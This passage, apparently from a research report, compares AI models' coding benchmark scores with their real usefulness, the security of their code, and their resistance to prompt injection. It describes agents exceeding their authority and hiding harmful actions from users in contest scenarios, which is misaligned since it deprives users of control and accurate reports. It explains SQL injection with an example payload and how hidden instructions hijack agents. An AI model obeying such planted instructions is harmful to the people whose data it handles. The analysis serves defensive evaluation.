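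To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues assume that each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, and that one is a poor substitute for the other. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, and no change in human effort, their model implies

*y* = (0.75 × *u*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here *u* is the previous stage's output as a multiple of its old level, and *y* is the same for the next stage. Doubling *u* raises *y* by only 43%, and no increase in *u* can raise *y* by more than 59%. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once for each of the five later stages predicts 9% more releases, close to the 10% the researchers measured. They chose the formula's values to fit these data, so the match shows that human bottlenecks could explain the pattern but does not prove that they do.

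More releases do not necessarily mean more useful software. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but each month's new apps together received roughly the same number of ratings in their first three months as before. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data leave out software that companies build for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

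People may also use AI for work that was hardly worth doing. For example, a researcher might use AI to spend an hour building a dashboard that she would have skipped if it had taken days. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. These figures are self-reported, and METR suspects that some of the highest responses are exaggerated.

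### Tests built from paid work

Some benchmarks use paid jobs to better reflect useful work. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, from February 2025, contains more than 1,400 freelance software jobs worth $1 million in total. The best model at launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26.2% of the coding tasks in the public part.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of freelance work, including architecture, video, data analysis and web applications. It has 240 projects worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder. Human graders compare an agent's result with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

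The best rate was 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives July 2026 results of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1% for Fable, a difference of less than one project. Fable's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but Opus and GPT-5.5 are only about five projects apart.

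OpenAI's GDPval uses professional tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare the models' work with that of people in the field. When GDPval launched in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied on 47% of the 220 tasks and GPT-5 on 38.8%, according to CoinGeek. Both scores are much higher than the 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index a month later. The choice of jobs in a benchmark can therefore affect the score more than the choice of leading model, even when all the jobs are realistic.

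Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the same tasks but compares models with each other in blind pairs. By June 2026, Opus 4.8 was first with a rating of 1,890, followed by GPT-5.5. Like an Arena score, this rating helps rank models but doesn't show how often a client would accept their work.

### Does a higher rank mean better work?

Fable 5 ranks above Opus 4.8 on both SWE-bench Verified and the Remote Labor Index, but both models score far lower on the second. Digital Applied (2026) lists them at 95.0% and 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified in June, while their automation rates on the Remote Labor Index are 15.8% and 8.3%. Much of that gap comes from the different kinds of work tested, because an agent that repairs Python well may still be bad at video. A score of 95% on one kind of job therefore reveals little about the success rate on another.

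METR's maintainer study allows a closer comparison because METR judged the same tasks in two ways. METR converted the results into time horizons, which are the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50% of the time.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
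| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5 came first on both measures, and 3.5 Sonnet came last or tied for last. The other three models were within 8 minutes of each other when judged by the tests, and their order reversed when judged by the maintainers. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the tasks vary too little in length, so the reversal could be chance. But GPT-5's lower rank under the maintainers' judgements is consistent with their complaints about its code.

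This evidence covers few models, so it supports only cautious conclusions. A large lead on a coding benchmark probably means that a model does better work of the same kind, but a small lead can disappear once people judge the code. The evidence against reading a score as a success rate is much stronger, because METR found a large gap in all three projects.

### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

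One reason for optimism is that the evidence is dated. The newest model in METR's maintainer study, Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. Among the five models studied, maintainers' complaints had already begun to shift from broken code to poor style, which is easier to fix. METR also thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. On the Remote Labor Index, the best automation rate rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026, though the latest models also had a better harness.

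AI may also be starting to relieve the bottlenecks after coding. Interactive agents increased the number of pull requests by much more than the formula from the autocomplete data predicts. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents speed up coding and also help directly with later stages. They think the gap between code and releases may narrow as agents take over more of those stages.

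Researchers disagree about how much of the recent gain comes from better models. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who had adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release. The agent's effect on their commits rose sharply once Opus 4.5 became available. Early users of autocomplete, whose model did not change, showed no similar rise, so the researchers attribute the increase more to the new model than to practice. But practice may matter more with an agent, which developers have to learn to direct, than with autocomplete.

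He and his colleagues could not separate the two explanations. Developers at their company were using AI more every month, so any date in that period could look like a turning point. When they tested a made-up model release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

Newer models almost certainly do more useful work, but their test scores have risen too, so the gap between the two may not have narrowed. In METR's study, the adjusted acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score, although that trend is weak and reverses for scikit-learn. From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, the SWE-bench Verified score rose by 6.4 points and the automation rate by 7.5, so the gap between them narrowed by only 1.1 points.

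Maintainers could test the optimists' case by reviewing Fable 5's changes in the same way. If the remaining problems are mostly about style, giving the agent each project's conventions and one round of comments should bring its acceptance rate close to that of the human-written changes.

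## Whether top-ranked models write secure code

A maintainer might accept a salon's booking page that lets a stranger read every customer's phone number. The page does what the owner asked, and it passes its tests because the people who wrote them considered only what customers would do.

### How working code can be exploitable

Suppose an agent writes the page where customers look up their bookings by email address. The page has to send a query to the database in a language called SQL, and the agent builds it by joining the customer's text to the rest of the instruction:

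```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
```

If Anna types her address, the database finds her bookings. An attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead. The first quotation mark ends the address early, so the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Since '1' always equals '1', the condition holds for every row, and the page shows everyone's bookings. Programmers call this SQL injection. The safe version is just as short:

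```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM bookings WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The database receives the instruction and the address separately, so it treats the customer's text only as an address to look for.

| What someone types | Unsafe version | Safe version |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's address | Anna's bookings | Anna's bookings |
| An address with no bookings | Nothing | Nothing |
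| `' OR '1'='1` | Everyone's bookings | Nothing |

Ordinary tests cover only the first two rows, so both versions pass. They might catch the flaw by luck if someone tried o'brien@example.com, because the apostrophe makes the unsafe version crash. A security test has to include the third row on purpose.

SQL injection is a textbook flaw, but agents still leave it in their code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models tasks built from eight real cases, most of them probably less obvious than the salon's. About 82% of the attempts produced working code, but 76% of those failed the security tests.

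### Two pass rates

Secure-code benchmarks run two hidden sets of tests and so produce two numbers. The functional rate is the share of tasks for which the code works. The joint rate is the share for which the code works and also withstands the attacks. Together they give the risk in code that looks finished:

risk = 1 − (joint rate / functional rate)

Across all of Wu and colleagues' tasks, 91.1% of Claude Fable 5's solutions worked, and 25.1% both worked and were secure. About 72% of the working solutions (1 − 25.1/91.1) therefore contained a vulnerability.

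A security rate means little without a measure of whether the programs work, because a program that does nothing is hard to exploit. Metrics with the same name can also measure different things. "SecPass" is the share of programs that are both working and secure on one benchmark, but the share that are secure, working or not, on another. *MACGen* (2026) calculates its security rate only over programs that compile.

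Researchers chose these tasks because each one invites a particular vulnerability, so the 72% is not an estimate for all AI-written code. A function that formats dates, for example, gives an attacker far fewer opportunities. But the tests mostly check for the known flaw, so code that passes may contain others. They also don't cover attacks on the agent itself while it works.

### Attacking whole web applications

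BaxBench, from 2025, tests how well models write back ends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and answer requests from untrusted users. A model must write 28 applications in each of 14 frameworks, across six programming languages, for a total of 392 tasks. The benchmark first checks that each application works and then attacks it while it runs. For an application that converts ZIP files, for example, the attacks are attempts to read secrets from the server and to overwrite or delete its files.

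Security experts wrote these attacks by hand and missed some flaws. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes a system that generates attacks automatically. Its attacks showed that more of the same solutions were insecure, partly because they covered more kinds of weakness. The researchers checked all 71 generated security tests by hand and judged only one unsound, so the expert attacks had probably made models look somewhat safer than they were. However, attacks that overload the server were often spurious in both sets because they relied on limits that the task never specified, which made models look less safe than they were.

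### Features that people once got wrong

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks in which agents add features to large existing Python projects. "Vibe coding" means describing software to an agent and barely reading the code it writes. The researchers chose projects whose developers had introduced a vulnerability and later fixed it. For each task, they took the version before the fix and removed the vulnerable feature. An AI agent then wrote a request for that feature without mentioning security. The security tests came from the developers' fixes, and the researchers revised any that would have rejected a safe alternative.

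One task removes the function that checks passwords in Django. The secure version does a dummy calculation when an account has no usable password, so that the reply takes about as long as usual. Claude 4 Sonnet's version returned immediately. It passed the functional tests, but an attacker could time the replies to find out which usernames exist.

In the first results, which are now out of date, Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent harness had the highest share of working features, at 57.0%. Only 11.8% of its features both worked and were secure, so 79% of the working ones were vulnerable. Gemini 3 Pro had a slightly higher share of features that both worked and were secure, 12.9%, although only 37.1% of its features worked.

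Newer results come from Endor Labs, which sells security software and so benefits if AI-written code looks dangerous. It runs commercial agents on SusVibes tasks and asks them to follow security best practices. The figures below combine *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) with an update from four days later, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026).

| Model | Harness | Works | Works and is secure | Risk in working code |
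|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 87.2% | 36.9% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 60.3% | 19.6% | 67% |

The joint rate has roughly tripled since the first results, but the comparison is rough because Endor Labs uses different harnesses and scoring rules. Small gaps in the table mean little. *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (Compagna, 2026) put Sol's joint rate at 23.5% in July, more than 3 points above the September figure. Endor Labs also ran 20 of the tasks ten times, and its *Agent Security League* recommends allowing 2 to 3 points either way for variation between runs.

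These scores exclude passes in which the agent remembered or looked up the published fix, and the exclusion changes which model comes first. With those passes counted, Opus 5 had a joint rate of 46.4% and Fable 5.1 had 41.3%. Excluding them lowers Opus's rate by 14 points and Fable's by only 4, which puts Fable ahead. A language model makes the final decision about which passes to exclude, so the order of the two models depends partly on its accuracy.

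### Flaws that agents avoid and flaws they miss

Wu and colleagues built LSCBench, a broader benchmark than SusVibes, from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. They turned each vulnerability into three tasks: filling in a missing function, rewriting a missing file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions never mention security, and the agents have no internet access. The best model, Fable 5, avoided a given vulnerability in all three tasks only 12% of the time.

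Some of the researchers work for Alibaba. Its model Qwen3.8-Max helped write the instructions and tests and was one of the six models tested. Qwen3.8-Max finished in the middle, so any advantage was probably small.

In one task, the agent rebuilds a service that connects storage drives by running a system command. Four models passed the parts of the command as a list, which is safe. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max joined them into one line of text, the same mistake as in the salon's query, so an attacker could run a second command by adding it to a folder's name. All six versions passed the functional tests.

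More testing by the agent doesn't necessarily make its code more secure. On a task to import settings from an archive, Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a problem with corrupt files. But it never tried a malicious file, and one used in the security tests ran unauthorized code on the server.

The six models did best on memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, where 34.3% of attempts both worked and were secure. Careful programmers add the check that prevents these errors without being told to. That rate was only 2.4% for tasks in which an attacker makes the server fetch something it shouldn't, and 0.7% for tasks in which the program reveals information it should withhold. Avoiding these flaws depends on a policy about what to allow, which the instructions didn't include.

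Some of these tasks may therefore be too demanding. In one, the instructions told the agent to read a file at an address supplied by the user. The original developers' fix allowed files from only one folder, and none of the six models added such a limit. An experienced developer should see the danger in letting strangers read any file on a server, but might have to ask which folders are safe, and the agent had nobody to ask. In 252 of the 450 tasks, no model wrote a secure solution, and it is hard to tell how many of those tasks were difficult and how many depended on an unstated rule. To address this, Endor Labs excludes from its scores the SusVibes tasks whose tests it considers too strict.

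### What a reminder changes

Wu and colleagues repeated LSCBench with four of the models after adding one sentence to the prompt, which asked for code that was secure and "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The added sentence helped some models a great deal.

| Model | Joint rate without reminder | Joint rate with reminder | Change in functional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
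| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

The first three models could evidently avoid many of the flaws but didn't do so unless asked. Adding a security reminder takes almost no effort, so it makes sense for anyone who uses an agent for sensitive code. But the reminder barely helped with flaws that depend on an unstated policy, and even with it, about 47% of Sol's working code was vulnerable.

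Reminders seem to help much less on SusVibes, but Zhao and colleagues' main results already included a general reminder. They also tried two stronger hints with Claude 4 Sonnet. When the agent first had to list the likely kinds of weakness, its joint rate rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but its functional rate fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. When the researchers told it which kind of weakness to avoid, its joint rate reached 15.1%, about six more tasks than with the general reminder. Newer models may make better use of such hints.

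### Whether the functional order holds

In Endor Labs' September table, the five models rank in the same order on both measures. On LSCBench without the reminder, they don't.

| Model | Works | Functional rank | Works and is secure | Joint rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 1 | 16.4% | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 2 | 25.1% | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 3 | 22.0% | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 4 | 24.7% | 2 |
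| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 5 | 21.3% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 6 | 18.0% | 5 |

Kimi K3 solved one more task than Fable 5 when the code only had to work, but 39 fewer when it also had to be secure. The gaps between most of the other models are small enough to be due to chance, especially since each model tried each task only once.

The two rankings are bound to agree somewhat, because code must work to count towards the joint rate. Measuring the share of working code that is vulnerable avoids this problem. DeepSeek completed far fewer tasks than Qwen or GLM, but about 75% of each model's working code was vulnerable.

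A large functional lead does not guarantee more secure code. In a June copy of Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for first on function at 84.9% when both ran in Cursor, but their joint rates were 24.0% and 11.2%. In Codex, GPT-5.5's functional rate fell to 62.6%, but its joint rate of 22.4% was still twice that of Opus in Cursor. A buyer who needs secure code therefore needs to check a security score too. Neither Endor Labs' September table nor the LSCBench table includes Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Fable 5.2, which led Arena's boards in November.

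The software framework an application is built on can affect its security more than the model that writes the code does. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, had two agents build the same web application and ran 33 attacks on the results. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 met 84.7% of the main security requirements, and Codex with GPT-5.4 met 83.3%. Applications built with FastAPI scored 92–96%, while those built with Next.js scored 73–75%. The study covers only 12 sessions. An application that meets 84.7% of its requirements also still has several security holes.

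### People write vulnerable code too

Every SusVibes task is a feature that a human developer first wrote with a vulnerability, so the original developers would score zero. That score doesn't show that agents write safer code than people. If developers avoid a certain flaw in 95 of 100 features, a benchmark built from past vulnerabilities contains only the other five. Neither SusVibes nor LSCBench includes a fair comparison, which would give developers the same requests, also without mentioning security.

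*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) cites Veracode's finding that AI-written code introduces 2.74 times as many vulnerabilities as human code. This figure deserves very little weight because it is second-hand, Veracode sells security testing, and the comparison would mean little unless people and models had done the same work.

Agents can also copy human mistakes. Wu and colleagues had security experts read 120 failed attempts and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. Memorized code can therefore lower a security score or raise it, depending on whether it dates from before or after the fix.

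Most evidence from software in everyday use consists of individual cases. Wu and colleagues cite reports of agent-written programs that stored secret access keys in plain text or had faulty log-ins, some of which attackers exploited. These cases show that the danger is real but not how common it is. Researchers can't measure that without knowing which code AI wrote, and a project's records often don't show this.

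### How much review and repair can recover

Models may be better at finding security flaws on request than at avoiding them in their own code without being told to. In November, Meta's Muse Wonder led Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a test of finding and patching security bugs, with a score of 80.36%. Agents on that test are told to look for a security bug, but coding agents usually aren't.

Results vary widely when AI models review code for security problems. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) compares three models, given the same instructions, on two sets of known problems. GPT-5.5 found 52% of the first set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32% and Claude Opus 4.7 found 18%. On the second set, Sonnet found 71%, GPT-5.5 found 61% and Opus found 37%. Only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus on the first set was clearly larger than chance would explain, so the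 study doesn't settle which model reviews best. In *Security Benchmark* by Appen, a company that sells data to AI developers, the best of 21 models found 62.4% of 141 vulnerabilities that people had confirmed.

If a reviewer caught 62% of the flaws in Fable 5's working LSCBench code, and every repair succeeded without breaking anything, the vulnerable share would fall from 72% to about 27%. If the reviewer caught only 18%, the share would fall to 59%. Review is worthwhile, but at these rates it would leave many flaws for people to find.

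A second model can help because models miss different flaws. Fable 5 secured 113 of the LSCBench tasks, while 198 were secured by at least one of the six models. A team choosing among the six models' answers would reach 198 only if it recognised a secure one every time.

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. It tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code on 48 tasks, five times each. The model's code worked in 94.2% of attempts and was both working and secure in 86.7%, so only about 8% of the working code was vulnerable. Asking the model for secure code raised the share that was both working and secure only to 87.9%, because less of the code worked. With the paper's self-evaluation method, that share reached 93.3%.

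The difference between 8% and Fable 5.1's 58% on SusVibes probably comes more from the tasks than from the models. Every SusVibes task is a feature that a human developer had already implemented insecurely, so it would be a much harder test of the same method.

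## Whether top-ranked models resist attack and keep to their authority

Insecure code can harm the salon's customers after an agent finishes its job, but an agent can also do harm while it works. Suppose the salon owner gives an agent access to her calendar, email and customer list. A rival could try prompt injection by posting a review with a hidden instruction to forward the list, which the agent might obey when it reads the review. Somebody could also openly ask the agent for something harmful, such as an email that tricks customers into revealing their card numbers, and keep pressing until it agrees. Even with no attacker, the agent might exceed its authority. If the owner asks it to sort out a double booking, it could cancel one of the appointments without checking with her.

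Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench don't measure any of this, and their tasks are ordinary code repairs that an agent has no reason to refuse. An agent that does well on one of the three may do badly on another. When OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Astra for release, it treated misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model as separate dangers.

### What an attack success rate means

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about a large public competition, put it at one success in every 25 chats, or 4%. That may sound low, but an attacker can simply try again. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

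1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An attacker with a 4% chance of success per attempt has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts (1 − 0.96⁵⁰). The table compares the 4% rate with 0.5% and 8.5%, the lowest and highest rates for any model in a later competition.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 4% | 34% | 87% | 98% |
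| 8.5% | 59% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from failed attempts, so later ones may be more likely to succeed. But an agent might also be vulnerable in 4% of situations and never in the rest, in which case fifty attempts in one situation would be no more likely to produce a success than one attempt. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts an attacker can make and whether the successes are concentrated in a few situations.

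### The public competition of 2025

Zou's figure comes from a contest that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, ran in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 agents in 44 simulated settings. Each agent had rules to follow, such as never showing one patient another patient's records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attacks, that more than 60,000 of them led an agent to break its rules, and that every model failed repeatedly.

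Those totals imply a success rate of about 3.4%, slightly below the 4% in the talk. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that the rate for individual models ranged from 1.5% to 6.7%, and that Anthropic's Claude models did best. The worst rate is more than four times the best, but the gap narrows with repeated attempts. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 53% at the lower rate and 97% at the higher one.

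Attacks hidden in material that an agent reads had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Both averages are higher than the overall 3.4%, so they can't be simple shares of all attempts. The large gap between them matters for coding agents, which constantly read bug reports, web pages and other people's code.

Zou and colleagues then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single attack made a model break the rules in 20% to 60% of the settings, depending on the model. With ten attacks per setting, most models broke the rules in nearly every setting. The rates are so high because every attack had already worked on at least one model, but a real attacker can also reuse attacks that worked on other models.

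More capable models, as measured by GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, tended to be slightly more robust to attack, but there were many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capability but very different robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, without a matching gain in robustness. More reasoning before answering made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but made almost no difference to o3-mini.

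### Later contests and newer models

Gray Swan held a second contest in late 2025 and repeated it in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 2025 round, which covered only prompt injection and involved 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user an answer that didn't reveal it. For example, an agent asked to check for urgent emails might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

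Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Even so, at least one attack on Opus succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. Attacks succeeded less often in coding tasks (2.5%) than in other uses of tools (4.8%), perhaps because the coding scenarios looked more like the models' safety training.

The attack success rate depends heavily on how the organisers count attempts. Participants could try an attack several times and submit it for judging only when it seemed to have worked. Their 8,648 successes were 3.2% of about 272,000 tries, but 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks they submitted. Comparing rates from two studies therefore requires knowing whether each one counted tries or submissions.

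The attackers could also read the agent's conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that criminals usually lack. The organisers had switched off extended reasoning for most of the models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit on how often a single-step attack would work, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The paper has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the contest. But participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and in most scenarios a program checked whether the harmful action had taken place, which left little room for favouritism.

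Capability was again only weakly related to robustness. Models with higher GPQA scores were slightly harder to attack, but the correlation between GPQA score and attack success (−0.31) was not statistically significant. With 13 models, its 95% range runs from about −0.73 to +0.29, so the contest results give little support for a strong relationship but don't rule one out. Comparisons between individual models are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were also more robust. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods probably matter more than raw capability.

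#### Why old attacks give false comfort

The researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model and found that how often an attack worked depended on which model it had first beaten. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A developer who tested Opus only with attacks collected from Qwen would have found no vulnerabilities, even though other attacks had beaten it.

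Zou makes a related criticism of fixed security benchmarks, whose attacks don't adapt to the model under test. A model can do well on one and still fail against a person who changes tactics. Contests avoid this problem, but their results depend on who takes part and how much effort they put into each model, so rounds are hard to compare.

The replay showed progress at Google. The stored attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time and on the newer Gemini 3 Pro 16% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro had an advantage because it was not in the contest, so nobody had designed attacks against it. But at most 369 of the stored attacks were collected from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked on it again, about 36% of the others must have worked too, so most of the improvement is probably real.

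#### Almost the same coding score, very different security

In late 2026, Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 safety benchmarks. On prompt injection, Google had gone from worst to best. Attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models were close behind. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

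The results for Kimi and Carbon are the clearest evidence that a coding score can't stand in for a security test. The two models were almost level at the top of Terminal-Bench 4.0, but Kimi was about 26 times as likely as Carbon to fall within 15 attacks. If the attacks were independent, the ratio per attack would be even larger, at about 6.7% for Kimi and 0.17% for Carbon.

The models at the top of Arena's Text, web development and agent boards come from Google and Anthropic, whose models also did best on prompt injection, so a high Arena rank in November coincided with good resistance to attack. The developer seems to be a better guide to resistance than the rank, but the improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 shows that a developer's record can change within a couple of years.

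Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia. There is no sign that the partnership helped Nvidia, whose model did worst on prompt injection. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Developers also publish their own results. OpenAI, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra is much more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Such claims can show whether a company's models are improving, but not how they compare with a rival's unless both faced the same attacks.

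### Government tests of Kimi and DeepSeek

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, also tests foreign models. In July 2026, it and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3, an open model that Moonshot had just released. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports average scores of 32.2% for Kimi, 76.2% for the leading American models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi completed an average of 17 of 32 steps and finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

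Kimi helped with all of this work without objecting, and its safeguards blocked none of it. This is a failure of the second kind, in which the user openly asks for something dangerous. Kimi scored lower than the best American models, so it is less useful to an attacker than they would be without their safeguards, but it may still be more useful than a stronger model that refuses. The two institutes concluded that Kimi could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if somebody gave it initial access and told it to. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

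The assessment supports a comparison of the models' skill, but it doesn't show how much better the American models are at refusing, because the institutes had switched off those models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capability. There is also reason to look for independent confirmation, since CAISI is a US government agency comparing American products with Chinese ones. UK AISI's involvement provides some, as does Gray Swan's result for the later Kimi K3.1 Pro.

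The closest evidence on resistance to hijacking that involved CAISI comes from the late-2025 contest, because three CAISI staff members co-wrote the paper. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each failed at least once in every scenario in which participants attacked them. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a closed model from a US company, so poor resistance at that time was not limited to Chinese or open-weight models. By late 2026, open models generally did worse than closed ones on Gray Swan's tracker. The difference matters to a company that runs an open model on its own computers, because it has to supply any outside filters itself.

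### When a safety score only measures capability

Some safety benchmarks largely repeat what a capability leaderboard already shows. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability and found that scores on many of the benchmarks rose with capability, according to the summary in Petrova and Burden's *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026). One example is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A model that knows more facts will tend to score higher on it.

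A company could release a more capable model and cite its higher score on such a benchmark as evidence of progress on safety, without having done any separate safety work. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. The higher score may still reflect a real benefit, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, but it gives a buyer little information beyond the capability score.

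Some safety benchmark scores do not improve as models become more capable. Scores on MACHIAVELLI, which measures power-seeking and unethical behaviour in text-based games, tended to get worse as capability rose. In a later study, honesty on the MASK benchmark did not correlate with general capability. A buyer who cares about these properties has to check them separately from capability.

In their own February 2026 study, Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering honesty, safety, manipulation, robustness, acceptance of human control, and scheming. In one type of scenario, a user with a flawed business plan claims to be an expert and pushes the model to withdraw its criticism. An AI judge scored each response from 1 to 5. For the 19 models that Petrova and Burden could compare with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the overall results had a correlation of 0.72 with the index.

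A correlation of 0.72 means that capability statistically accounts for about half of the differences between models (0.72 squared is 0.52). With only 19 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.89. The correlation also doesn't show that capability causes good behaviour, since the large closed developers may have both the most capable models and the biggest budgets for safety training. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open ones 3.41, but OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B came seventh. Mistral Large 3 came last, below two smaller models from the same company.

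The overall average also obscures poor robustness to hostile input, the weakness most relevant here. Robustness was the lowest-scoring of the six categories for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ranked first overall, scored 4.88 on safety but 4.03 on robustness. Models averaged 4.65 on plain harmful requests, which were among the easiest tests. Most models therefore refused obviously harmful requests but were less reliable when someone tried to get around the refusal. Gray Swan's tracker shows a similar pattern in newer models, whose safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

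The judge was Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude models took the first two places. Petrova and Burden report negligible bias towards Claude, and the judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with people's scores on 50 scenarios. But people and the judge often disagreed about exactly what a model had done wrong, so the judge's overall scores are more trustworthy than its findings about specific faults.

Petrova and Burden's correlation and the weaker one from the contest can both be right, because they cover different things. A capable model may be more honest and careful on average and still obey an instruction hidden in a web page. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by an alignment researcher, similarly argues that models behave better as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If a new model breaks its rules half as often and people give it ten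 times as much work, there will be five times as many violations.

### Going beyond the task when nobody attacks

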